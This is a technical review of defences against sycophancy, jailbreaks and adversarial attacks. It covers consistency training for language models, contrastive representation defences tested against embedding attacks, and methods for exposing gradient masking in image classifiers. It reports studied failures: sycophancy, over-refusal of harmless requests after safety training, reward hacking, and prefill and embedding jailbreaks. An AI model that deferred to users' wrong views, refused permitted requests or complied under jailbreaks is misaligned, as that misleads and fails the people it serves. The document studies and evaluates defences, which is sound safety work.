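*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two training methods. Both use pairs of prompts: a clean prompt $p$ and a wrapped prompt $p'$ that contains the same question or request plus added text.

The first method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), came from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. The model answers every clean prompt before training begins. The training program then fine-tunes it for one pass through the data to give the same answer $y$ to the wrapped prompt:

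$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}=-\sum_t\log p_\theta\big(y_t\mid p',\,y_{<t}\big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer (a word or part of a word), and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it.

The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), compares the model's internal activations while it reads the two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p')-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p)\big\|^2$$

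Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the representation of token $t$ after layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ are the weights before training. The target is frozen, as in FARE, but ACT does not search for the most damaging change. It also compares only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because training on all positions was unstable.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could help. They copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, while it read the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. Copying activations at a single layer gave only 65%, so ACT trains on all layers.

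### Results on sycophancy

Each training question came from one of three question-answering datasets and had an added statement that the user preferred a wrong answer. The test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The table shows the percentage of answers that avoided sycophancy and the accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions.

| Model | Avoids sycophancy: untrained | BCT | ACT | MMLU: untrained | BCT | ACT |
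|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

BCT and ACT did about equally well on the four Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest and least sycophantic model, BCT gained three points, while ACT gained less than one point and lost 2.5 points on MMLU.

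BCT trains a model on its own answers, so the model doesn't copy the weaknesses of an older one. When Irpan and colleagues used answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo instead, Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%.

The methods work differently inside the network. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the model became less sycophantic even though the distance between its activations on clean and wrapped prompts rose. A model can therefore learn to answer more consistently without its internal representations becoming more similar.

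### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only training examples in which the model refused the clean request but answered the same request wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. They measured the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the ClearHarm and WildguardTest test sets, and the percentage of requests the model refused (over-refusal) on two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful.

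| Model and training | ClearHarm attacks succeed | WildguardTest attacks succeed | XSTest harmless answered | WildJailbreak harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, untrained | 71.3 | 44.4 | 74.4 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, BCT | 3.5 | 17.4 | 72.1 | 90.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B, ACT | 13.5 | 24.6 | 75.6 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
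| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |

BCT was the stronger defence on every model. It also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 2% before training. In the terms used for image classifiers, training had moved the boundary between answering and refusing too far, so the model also refused harmless requests that resembled the jailbreaks in its training data.

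Irpan and colleagues conclude that ACT had "virtually no impact" on refusals of harmless requests. That holds for the Gemma models. On Gemini, the share of XSTest prompts answered fell by eight points, but that is only seven of 86 prompts and could be chance. BCT's 25-point drop on WildJailbreak is too large to be chance, even with only 105 prompts.

A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which responses counted as refusals. On responses chosen because they were hard to classify, Irpan and colleagues agreed with this automated judge on 91% of unsafe-answer labels but only 79% of refusal labels. The over-refusal figures are therefore less reliable than the figures for unsafe answers.

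Some of the over-refusal may be avoidable. Milder BCT settings caused less over-refusal but gave smaller safety gains. Developers also normally add training examples in which the model answers harmless but suspicious-looking requests. Irpan and colleagues left these examples out to compare the methods in isolation. Adding ACT to BCT did not help. The model still answered about 76% of harmless prompts, and average attack success was 6.6%, compared with 5.7% for BCT alone.

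### Training on the model's own responses

BCT trains the model on answers written in advance. In use, however, the model continues from its own earlier words, which may already have started to go along with the user's opinion. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, train on those words directly. The model writes its own response to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy that sees only the clean prompt scores each token. The penalty for a token is

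$$\delta_t=\log p_\theta\big(y_t\mid p',\,y_{<t}\big)-\log p_{\theta_0}\big(y_t\mid p,\,y_{<t}\big).$$

If the model gives the token "B" a probability of 0.6 when the prompt includes the user's opinion, and the frozen copy gives it 0.1 without the opinion, the penalty is $\ln 6\approx1.8$.

On average, the three models adopted a wrong suggestion in 15.4% of answers without training, 11.2% with BCT and 8.1% with the new method. The two methods did about equally well on a fixed set of jailbreaks, with at most 4% of attacks succeeding on any model. Against an attacker that adapts to each defended model, the new method stopped about 99% of attacks. BCT stopped fewer, but the size of the difference is unclear because the paper's abstract reports 87% for BCT and its results section reports an average of about 95%.

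The two methods differed more in their side effects. Jailbreak training with BCT reduced gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to single-digit accuracy on all three tests of general ability, and the model refused many more harmless requests. The new method preserved much more of the model's ability, though BCT's learning rate was ten times higher in these runs, which may explain part of the damage. The new method is slower. Three of its sycophancy training runs took about 48 hours in total, while six BCT runs took about 2.5 hours, including the time to generate the answers.

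### Other internal targets and the position of the added text

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) extended ACT to other parts of the network. One of their methods matches attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier token. This method reduced jailbreaks the most on average across five open models, though its lead over ACT was within the margin of error. BCT's clear lead in Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak tests therefore does not hold generally.

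Some training also carried over between problems. BCT on jailbreak data alone made a model less sycophantic.

For other problems, only BCT worked. One kind of attack supplies the opening words of the model's reply. BCT eliminated the extra compliance this causes, while the internal methods had almost nothing to learn from, probably because these models read from left to right. Text placed after a request cannot change the activations on the request itself, so the clean and wrapped activations there already match. In another test, a user repeatedly rejected the model's answers until its replies began to resemble distress. BCT nearly eliminated such replies in Gemma 3 27B, but all three internal methods made them more common than before training.

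The effect of consistency training on a model's response to stated opinions also depends on where the opinion appears in the prompt. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with BCT, ACT, attention matching and a reinforcement learning method. All the methods used the same questions, each preceded by a hint about the answer. Every method reduced the influence of wrong hints in that position. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of its influence, and BCT made Llama 3.1 8B follow it more than before training.

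To test whether hints near the end are simply more persuasive, Gupta, Zhang and Jin compared hints that the untrained model followed about equally often in different positions. ACT on Llama still removed 82% of the influence of hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% of the influence of those placed after them.

Varying the hint's position during training made BCT work for hints at the end of the prompt on both models, but on Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the start.

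### When the hint is right and the clean answer is wrong

A user's hint can be correct when the model's own answer is wrong. Gupta, Zhang and Jin added either a correct or a wrong hint to questions that the models had answered wrongly without one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both kinds far less often, and the drop was about as large for correct hints as for wrong ones. Ignoring a correct hint is the language-model version of an invariance-based failure, because the hint should have changed the answer but did not.

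The training targets help explain this. About a fifth of the training hints (239 of 1,213) were correct. On 144 of those questions, Gemma 2 2B's own answer disagreed with the hint, so BCT trained it to repeat a mistake that the user had just corrected. The same happened on 114 questions for Llama.

One variant of BCT improved the targets by keeping correct ones, replacing wrong ones when the hint was right, and dropping the remaining questions. The trained models still did not distinguish good hints from bad ones, and their protection against wrong hints weakened. Gupta, Zhang and Jin suggest that a more promising approach is reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, with hints that are right half the time. They tested only small models that answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning first.

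The original behaviour can also be bad in other ways. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately trained 108 models to misbehave and then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and emergent misalignment (the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of harmful examples). But it usually increased sycophancy, which fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

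Some of the seven methods generate several answers and train on the one that scores highest on some measure, such as the model's own confidence. Africa and Mani prove that this selection increases misbehaviour if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad. Suppose a model confirms a user's wrong sum in 60% of its answers, and is always more confident when it does. The most confident of three answers then avoids this mistake only if all three do, which happens $0.4^3 = 6.4\%$ of the time. Training on the selected answers would push the rate of wrong confirmations from 60% towards 94%.

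Africa and Mani found that training on the model's own answers without any selection explained much of the reduction in reward hacking and emergent misalignment, so selection was not the main cause. Gupta, Zhang and Jin ran a similar control by training models on BCT's answers with the hints removed from the prompts. For the type of hint used in training, this achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction in hint-following on Gemma, but it made Llama follow hints more. Studies therefore need this kind of control before they credit consistency with an improvement.

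Experiments on models trained to misbehave show that a model's behaviour on clean prompts needs checking before consistency training, but not how often the training would make an ordinary model worse. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model already refused, and they warn that training without such a filter could make a model consistently unsafe.

### A triplet loss for harmful requests

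Consistency training teaches a model to give similar responses but has no loss term that keeps harmful and harmless requests apart. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) adds one. The method builds on circuit breakers, an earlier defence that preserves a model's representations of harmless text and pushes those of harmful text away from their original values, so the model tends to produce nonsense when an attack gets past its refusals.

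The new defence needs labelled examples, 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful, each consisting of a prompt and a response. Let $h$ be a representation in the original model, $h'$ the same text's representation in the model under training, and $c$ the average of the new harmful representations in the batch. The two main terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}=\max\big(0,\;d(h',c)-d(h',h)+m_1\big)$$

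$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}=\max\big(0,\;d(h',h)-d(h',c)+m_2\big)$$

where $d$ combines Euclidean and cosine distance. The first term draws harmful representations towards their common centre and pushes them away from where they used to be. The second keeps harmless representations near their old positions and away from the harmful centre. A third term keeps the model's output probabilities on harmless text close to the original ones.

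Each main term is a triplet loss, which compares one distance that should be small with one that should be large. Unlike InfoNCE, it drops to zero once the second distance exceeds the first by at least a set margin. Suppose the margin $m_1$ is 3 and a harmful representation lies 2 from the centre and 4 from its old position. The loss is 2 − 4 + 3 = 1, and it reaches zero if the second distance grows to 5. The margins $m_1$ and $m_2$ are distances between representations, not between prompts.

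Ordinary harmful prompts make weak training examples because the model already refuses most of them, so their representations may contain little information about what happens when it complies. Simko and colleagues therefore use a form of adversarial training inside the network to find hard negatives, which are harmful representations that resemble harmless ones. They insert a small extra module at a randomly chosen layer, train it to make the model produce the harmful response, and switch to a new layer every 30 steps. The resulting representations make up 30% of the harmful examples.

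### Two judges, two verdicts

The hardest test let the attacker control the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. This requires access to the model's weights, so it mainly applies to openly released models. Simko and colleagues ran six versions of the attack on each of 41 harmful requests and kept the most harmful result for each request. Two automated judges then decided whether the attack had succeeded. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3 8B. RepBend is a variant of circuit breakers that also draws harmful representations together.

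| Defence | HarmBench judge | StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 | 90.24 |
| Circuit breakers | 90.24 | 29.27 |
| RepBend | 73.17 | 39.02 |
| Triplet, harmless examples not pushed from the harmful centre | 78.05 | 7.32 |
| Triplet | 65.85 | 12.20 |
| Triplet with hard negatives | 75.61 | 4.88 |

For the basic triplet defence, the HarmBench judge counted 27 successful attacks and the StrongREJECT judge counted 5, so they disagreed about at least 22 of the 41 requests.

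Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge gives too much weight to the opening words, so a response that begins by complying and then turns into nonsense counts as a successful attack. StrongREJECT scores how harmful the response is, and they count scores above 0.5 as successes. For a defence that works by making the model incoherent, StrongREJECT comes closer to measuring whether the attacker gets usable information, which is what matters. But if the HarmBench judge's verdicts are even partly right, the attack still works far more often than 12% of the time. People would have to read the disputed responses to settle the disagreement.

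On Llama, the triplet defence beats the two older methods under both judges, but the effects of its individual parts depend on the judge. Adding hard negatives lowers attack success from 12% to 5% according to StrongREJECT but raises it from 66% to 76% according to HarmBench. Pushing harmless representations away from the harmful centre helps according to HarmBench but hurts according to StrongREJECT. On Mistral 7B, the triplet defence has lower attack success than circuit breakers under StrongREJECT (34% compared with 41%) but higher attack success under HarmBench (98% compared with 85%).

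The headline figures also come from different judges and different versions of the method. The paper reports falls relative to circuit breakers from 29% to 5% under embedding attacks and from 14% to 0% under a strong attack on the prompt text. The embedding result uses StrongREJECT and the version with hard negatives, while the text result uses HarmBench and the basic version, which has none. The text result is less sensitive to the choice of judge, since both judges found no successful attacks against the basic version on 80 requests.

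The training hardly changed general ability. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4% to 74.3%, whereas RepBend reduced it to 49.1%. On one problem about counting insects in a garden, the RepBend model began correctly but then produced repeated fragments of words. Simko and colleagues warn that their own models could also become incoherent if they treat a harmless request as harmful. They did not test the defence on harmless requests that look harmful, so its rate of over-refusal is unknown.

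## Testing whether measured robustness is real

For language models, the measured success of an attack can depend on which judge scores the response. An image classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but its accuracy under any attack is still only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and the bound can be very loose because a better attack might cause many more errors.

A common cause of a loose bound is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients do not lead an attack to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences presented at one leading conference as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other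 partly.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed an invariance penalty on a network's raw class scores, or logits. Adversarial training teaches a network to give a cat photograph and its attacked copy the same label. It does not teach the network that the copy resembles that photograph more than it resembles other cats. Logit pairing adds this information:

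$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ALP}}=J+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\big\|^2$$

Here $J$ is the classification loss on a mixture of clean and attacked images, $f(x_i)$ is the list of class scores for the clean image $x_i$, $x_i'$ is the attacked copy of $x_i$, $m$ is the number of pairs in the batch, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

On ImageNet, logit pairing appeared to improve robustness to targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class. The attacker had a budget of 16/255 for changing each colour value. Adversarial training on the same mixture of images kept 3.9% accuracy, and logit pairing raised this to 27.9%. A second architecture reached 30.2%. However, the attacks took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each. Moving a colour value to the edge of the budget takes eight full steps, so the attack had little opportunity to change direction.

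Kannan and colleagues also tested two methods that need less computation because they use no attacks during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of two randomly chosen clean images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large scores. On MNIST, squeezing combined with random noise kept 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. Neither penalty compares an image with an altered copy of itself, so it is unclear why either would move the decision boundary away from the image.

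### What longer attacks found

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested an ImageNet network that the method's developers had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the developers' own test code lowered accuracy significantly. Under targeted attack with up to 1,000 steps, the network classified only 0.6% of images correctly, and the attacker obtained the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. When the attacker would accept any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%.

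To see why short attacks had failed, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss as a height around individual test images. They moved each image along two directions, the signs of the gradient and a random pattern of plus and minus ones. Compared with an undefended network, the logit-pairing network sometimes had a lower loss close to the image and a "bumpier" surface around it. PGD increases the loss by following the local slope, so small bumps can slow it down. Attacks on the logit-pairing network took more steps to succeed, but both networks ended up with roughly 0% accuracy at a budget of 16/255.

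The training procedure also differed from proper adversarial training. Its attacks pushed each image towards a chosen wrong class instead of maximising the loss on the correct class, so the network did not train on the worst permitted change.

The 0.6% figure leaves open whether the published method works. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their figures came from different, unreleased networks. The released network was also trained with a classification loss on clean images only, whereas they mainly recommended a mixture of clean and attacked images.

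### Cheap pairing and pairing with adversarial training

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested the recommended mixture and both low-compute methods in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They first searched for the most damaging step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack from many random starting points, called restarts. The table gives MNIST accuracy in per cent at a budget of 76.5/255. The default attack takes 40 steps of 2.55/255, and the stronger one takes 200 steps of 50/255.

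| Training | Default PGD | Stronger PGD | Stronger PGD, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Adversarial training, half the images attacked | 95.6 | 93.1 | 88.2 |
| The same, with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2 | 95.3 | 89.9 |

The low-compute methods had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Suppose only one starting point in 1,000 leads to a successful attack on an image. The attack will almost always fail on a single attempt but succeed at least once in 10,000. When Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss from every restart, they found images like this, where only a rare starting point took the loss above $\ln 10\approx2.3$. Above that level, the correct class has a probability below 10%, so at least one of the other nine classes must be more likely.

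Adversarial logit pairing held up better, but its benefit depended on the adversarial training used with it. The next table gives accuracy under the strongest PGD attack on each dataset. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and the perturbation budget for the last two rows is 16/255.

| Dataset | Half attacked | Half attacked, with pairing | All attacked | All attacked, with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
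| MNIST | 88.2 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.4 | 13.5 | 16.3 | 16.5 |

Pairing added two to four points when half the training images were attacked, but gave no consistent gain when all of them were. On Tiny ImageNet, attacking every training image without pairing worked better than attacking half of them with pairing. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two could be chance. Mosbach and colleagues say it is unclear whether the remaining gain is real robustness or another effect of a distorted loss surface. The gain is far smaller than the 24 points in the original ImageNet comparison.

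### Why a penalty between outputs can mask gradients

An invariance penalty compares the network's output on the clean image with its output on the altered copy that the training attack finds. Training can lower this penalty by making the output stable over the whole permitted region. It can lower it just as much by shaping the loss surface so that the attack stops at a copy with nearly the same output and misses a more damaging one nearby.

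Adversarial training is open to the same problem, but its loss compares the attacked output with a fixed label, whereas an output penalty compares two outputs of the network itself. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* suggests that this lets a network overfit to the training attack and reach a state where most gradient-based attacks work poorly. The TRADES divergence is also at its minimum of zero on the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero and the attack has to start from a slightly perturbed copy.

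The experiments show that masking can appear by chance. On CIFAR-100, two ResNet-18 runs with identical settings but different random seeds gave these accuracies in per cent:

| Run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 53.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Unstable | 55.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

A researcher who looked only at clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD would choose the unstable network, whose accuracy under AutoAttack is about half that of the other network. Square Attack is a random search that uses no gradients, so misleading gradients do not hinder it.

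All ten runs were unstable with a penalty weight of 1, seven with a weight of 3, and none with a weight of 6, so a heavier penalty did not cause more masking. Instability was rarer on CIFAR-10, where one run in six was unstable with a weight of 1 and none with the higher weights. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made it more common.

A quantity called the first-order stationary condition can detect the problem during training. For an attack that has reached the image $x^k$ after $k$ steps, it is

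$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\;\nabla_x\ell(x^k)\big\rangle.$$

This value estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the slope at $x^k$ stayed the same. A value near zero means the attack has converged, while a large value means it has not. In unstable runs, the value jumped. At the same time, training accuracy on attacked images caught up with accuracy on clean images and sometimes exceeded it, which should not happen if the attack works.

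Adding random noise to ten batches whenever the value crossed a threshold raised the affected runs' average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, matching the stable runs. The divergence term's gradient also spiked when the instability began, while the classification term's gradient stayed steady. Both findings suggest that the penalty is involved, but they do not show exactly how.

### A test in six steps

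Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does more damage than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not increase the attacker's success.

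Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers were wrong to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound, because the list does not cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had already given the same warning. The following steps therefore use the signs only as reasons to distrust a result. An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack in every step.

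1. Run PGD with more steps, several step sizes and more restarts until accuracy stops falling. First try the attack on an undefended network, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 should be about 0%. If it is well above that, the attack is faulty. On the defended network, a large drop after the first few dozen steps means that the original figure was false, and so does a one-step attack that beats PGD. Also raise the budget. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so accuracy above 10% on ten balanced classes shows that the attack is failing.

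2. Attack with several losses. Cross-entropy stops working when a network is very confident, because its gradient shrinks with the probability of the wrong classes. With two classes, a lead of 10 in the scores multiplies the gradient by about 1/22,000, and a lead of 200 multiplies it by about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Multiplying all the scores by 20 can produce this effect without changing any answer. Croce and Hein avoid it with a loss that divides the correct class's lead over its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the others score 8 and 2, the ratio is 2/8, and it stays the same when all three scores are 20 times larger. Across 43 models, changing from cross-entropy to this loss lowered average accuracy under their improved PGD from 54.0% to 48.5%. If accuracy falls sharply when only the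 loss changes, the earlier figure measured a weakness of the loss.

3. Run AutoAttack. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one for each of the losses just described, with an attack that looks for the smallest successful change and with Square Attack. It lowered the published robust accuracy of 13 out of more than 50 models by over 10 points. A small gap from PGD is normal. In the CIFAR-100 experiments with TRADES, it averaged 4 points in stable runs and 15 in unstable ones. A gap of the second size means that the PGD figure is false. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, so a small gap does not end the procedure.

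4. Compare gradient-free attacks with PGD separately. The study of TRADES classed a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. A gradient-free attack that fails is weaker evidence. SPSA, which estimates a slope from the loss at random nearby points, left the logit-squeezing network on MNIST with 54.1% accuracy in a single run, although the true figure was at most 5.0%.

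5. Attack the representation as well as the label. Search for the permitted change that moves the encoder's output furthest, or that moves it closest to an image of another class, and then check the classifier's answer. If this succeeds on images that survived the label attacks, the classifier's last layers were hiding a usable direction. If the representation moves a long way but the answer does not change, the robustness depends on the present classifier and may disappear when someone trains a new one on the same encoder.

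6. Write an attack for the particular defence. If part of the network has no useful gradient, run it normally but substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If the defence is random, average the gradient over many draws. If it adds a component to an existing network, attack the original network and reuse the altered images. Any clear drop below AutoAttack means that AutoAttack's figure was also too high. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, has several examples. One defence that adds a special block to a robust network fell from 71.3% under AutoAttack to 64.2% when the attack also used images computed on the original network. Another, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, fell from 18.5% to 7.4% after more restarts of two attacks.

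### Applying the test to C-LEAD

In *C-LEAD*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025) train an encoder with a contrastive loss on CIFAR-10. Each original image forms two positive pairs, one with a copy altered by PGD and one with a copy altered by C&W, an attack that raises the strongest wrong class's score relative to the correct one. They then freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier. The table gives their accuracies in per cent at a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255.

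| Network | Untrained: FGSM | PGD | C&W | With C-LEAD: FGSM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 18.4 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 25.8 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 19.7 | 14.3 | 17.6 | 53.2 | 61.0 | 58.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.5 | 15.6 | 16.4 | 55.3 | 68.7 | 59.9 |

"Untrained" here means an ordinary classifier without the defence. These networks fail the check in the first step because they keep 13% to 16% accuracy under an attack that should reduce it to almost zero.

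With C-LEAD, all three networks are also more accurate under PGD than under one-step FGSM, which is the first of the five warning signs. The difference is 13 points on ResNet-50. Ghosh and colleagues note that training used PGD and C&W but not FGSM. That could explain the pattern if the network had learned to recognise examples made by its training attacks, but this would not make it robust.

Ghosh and colleagues do not report the number of attack steps, the step sizes or any restarts. C&W partly covers the second step of the test because it uses a different loss, but they report no results for AutoAttack, a gradient-free attack, an attack on the representation or an attack written for C-LEAD. The larger-budget results do not help either, because the table uses a budget of 0.06 for the undefended networks and 0.08 for the defended ones. The table also gives only one clean accuracy for each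 architecture, so the defence's effect on clean images is unknown.

The figures do support the modest claim that the defended networks classify more of these particular altered images correctly than the undefended ones. The lowest figure for each network is also an upper bound on its robust accuracy, so robust accuracy is at most 55.3% for ResNet-50 and 21.6% for ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 bound is low for a contrastive method, since DynACL reached 45.0% under AutoAttack with a frozen ResNet-18 and a linear classifier. The 68.7% accuracy that ResNet-50 kept under PGD would be remarkable if it were real, because the best single ResNet-50 on RobustBench has 49.3%. The code is public, so anyone can run the missing attacks.

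### The leaderboard in 2026

In early April 2026, the network behind Brau and colleagues' figure of 74% led RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. Second place went to the same network with an extra operation that suppresses small variations in its features. This version had scored higher than the original under AutoAttack, at 75.3%, but an attack that approximated the operation's gradient reduced its robust accuracy to 73.1%. On CIFAR-100, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench was 42.7%, for a network that used 50 million generated images.

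None of the ten leading CIFAR-10 entries mentions contrastive learning in its title. One title names an invariance penalty, a modified form of the KL divergence in TRADES, and that entry ranks ninth on CIFAR-10 with 67.7% and fourth on CIFAR-100 with 39.2%. The leaderboard does not list training losses, so more of the leading entries may use such penalties. The tenth entry, for instance, has the same network design, number of generated images and accuracies as a baseline that Huang and colleagues trained with the TRADES loss. Their best result, 72.0% with alignment to a diffusion model, would rank third if the leaderboard confirmed it.

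Defences that mainly rearrange the representation rank much lower. An entry based on metric learning, which trains distances between representations directly, has 47.4% robust accuracy. One that restricts the hidden representation has 0.3%, and one that trains the network to form clusters has 0.0%, although these last two classify about 90% of clean images correctly.

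## Testing for failures that training has moved elsewhere

AutoAttack scores a classifier against the label of the original image. If an altered image of a 3 now shows a 5 and the classifier still labels it 3, the test counts that label as correct. Training can therefore raise measured robustness by making a classifier ignore changes that alter the true label. To detect this, a tester needs images whose true label has changed, and usually needs people to label them.

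### Changing the picture while the scores stay fixed

Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier whose input can be reconstructed exactly from its output. This is impossible with an ordinary network, which discards information about the image. Their network turns an image with $d$ colour values into $d$ output numbers. On ImageNet, the first 1,000 numbers, $z_s$, are the class scores, and the rest, $z_n$, play no part in the classification. The network misclassifies 29.5% of test images, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-18.

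The attack changes what a picture shows by combining $z_s$ from one image with $z_n$ from another and running the network backwards on the combination. The resulting picture looks like the second image but has exactly the class scores of the first. A gradient-based version of the attack gave nearly the same result on an ordinary 152-layer residual network.

The paper's abstract says that the hidden activations stay unchanged, but this is true only of the class scores. The network is invertible, so two different images must produce different outputs, and here the difference is in $z_n$. The attack shows that the scores contain little of what people use to recognise an object. Because it doesn't limit how much the image can change, it doesn't show that a small change would leave the scores unchanged.

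Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss. It rewards class information in $z_s$ but does not penalise class information left in $z_n$. If the background alone reveals the class in the training data, the scores can rely on the background and leave the object's shape in $z_n$. Their independence cross-entropy adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from $z_n$:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid z_s)+\log q_\phi(y\mid z_n)\big]$$

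Here $p_\theta$ and $q_\phi$ are the probabilities that the main and second classifiers assign to the correct class. Training adjusts the second classifier to raise $q_\phi$ and the network to lower it. If $p_\theta$ is 0.9 and $q_\phi$ is 0.8, the loss is −0.12. It falls to −2.20 if $q_\phi$ drops to 0.1, which is chance level for ten classes. An invertible network can't delete the class information in $z_n$, so it has to move that information into $z_s$. The full method also includes a likelihood term that makes training more stable.

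The experiments tested the new loss on MNIST digits with a planted shortcut. In one version, the position of a single added pixel revealed the class during training, and the test images lacked that pixel. An ordinary residual network got 74% of these test images wrong, the invertible network 57%, and the invertible network with the new loss 35%. When the background texture was the shortcut, the error rates were 88%, 74% and 60%. The paper's reported improvement of up to 38 percentage points uses the ordinary network as its baseline. Between the two invertible networks, the new loss reduced errors by 22 points in the pixel test and 14 in the texture test. None of the comparisons between the two losses used an attack within a pixel budget, so they don't show whether the new loss affects sensitivity-based adversarial examples.

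### Invariance-based examples within a budget

Tramèr and colleagues apply the same perturbation budget to sensitivity-based and invariance-based adversarial examples. People must see a different class in an invariance-based example, so an altered image that no longer shows any class does not count. Without the budget, any ordinary 8 that the classifier misread as a 3 would trivially count as an altered 3.

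Two changes to an image can be equally large in pixel distance but affect its meaning very differently. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, but random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

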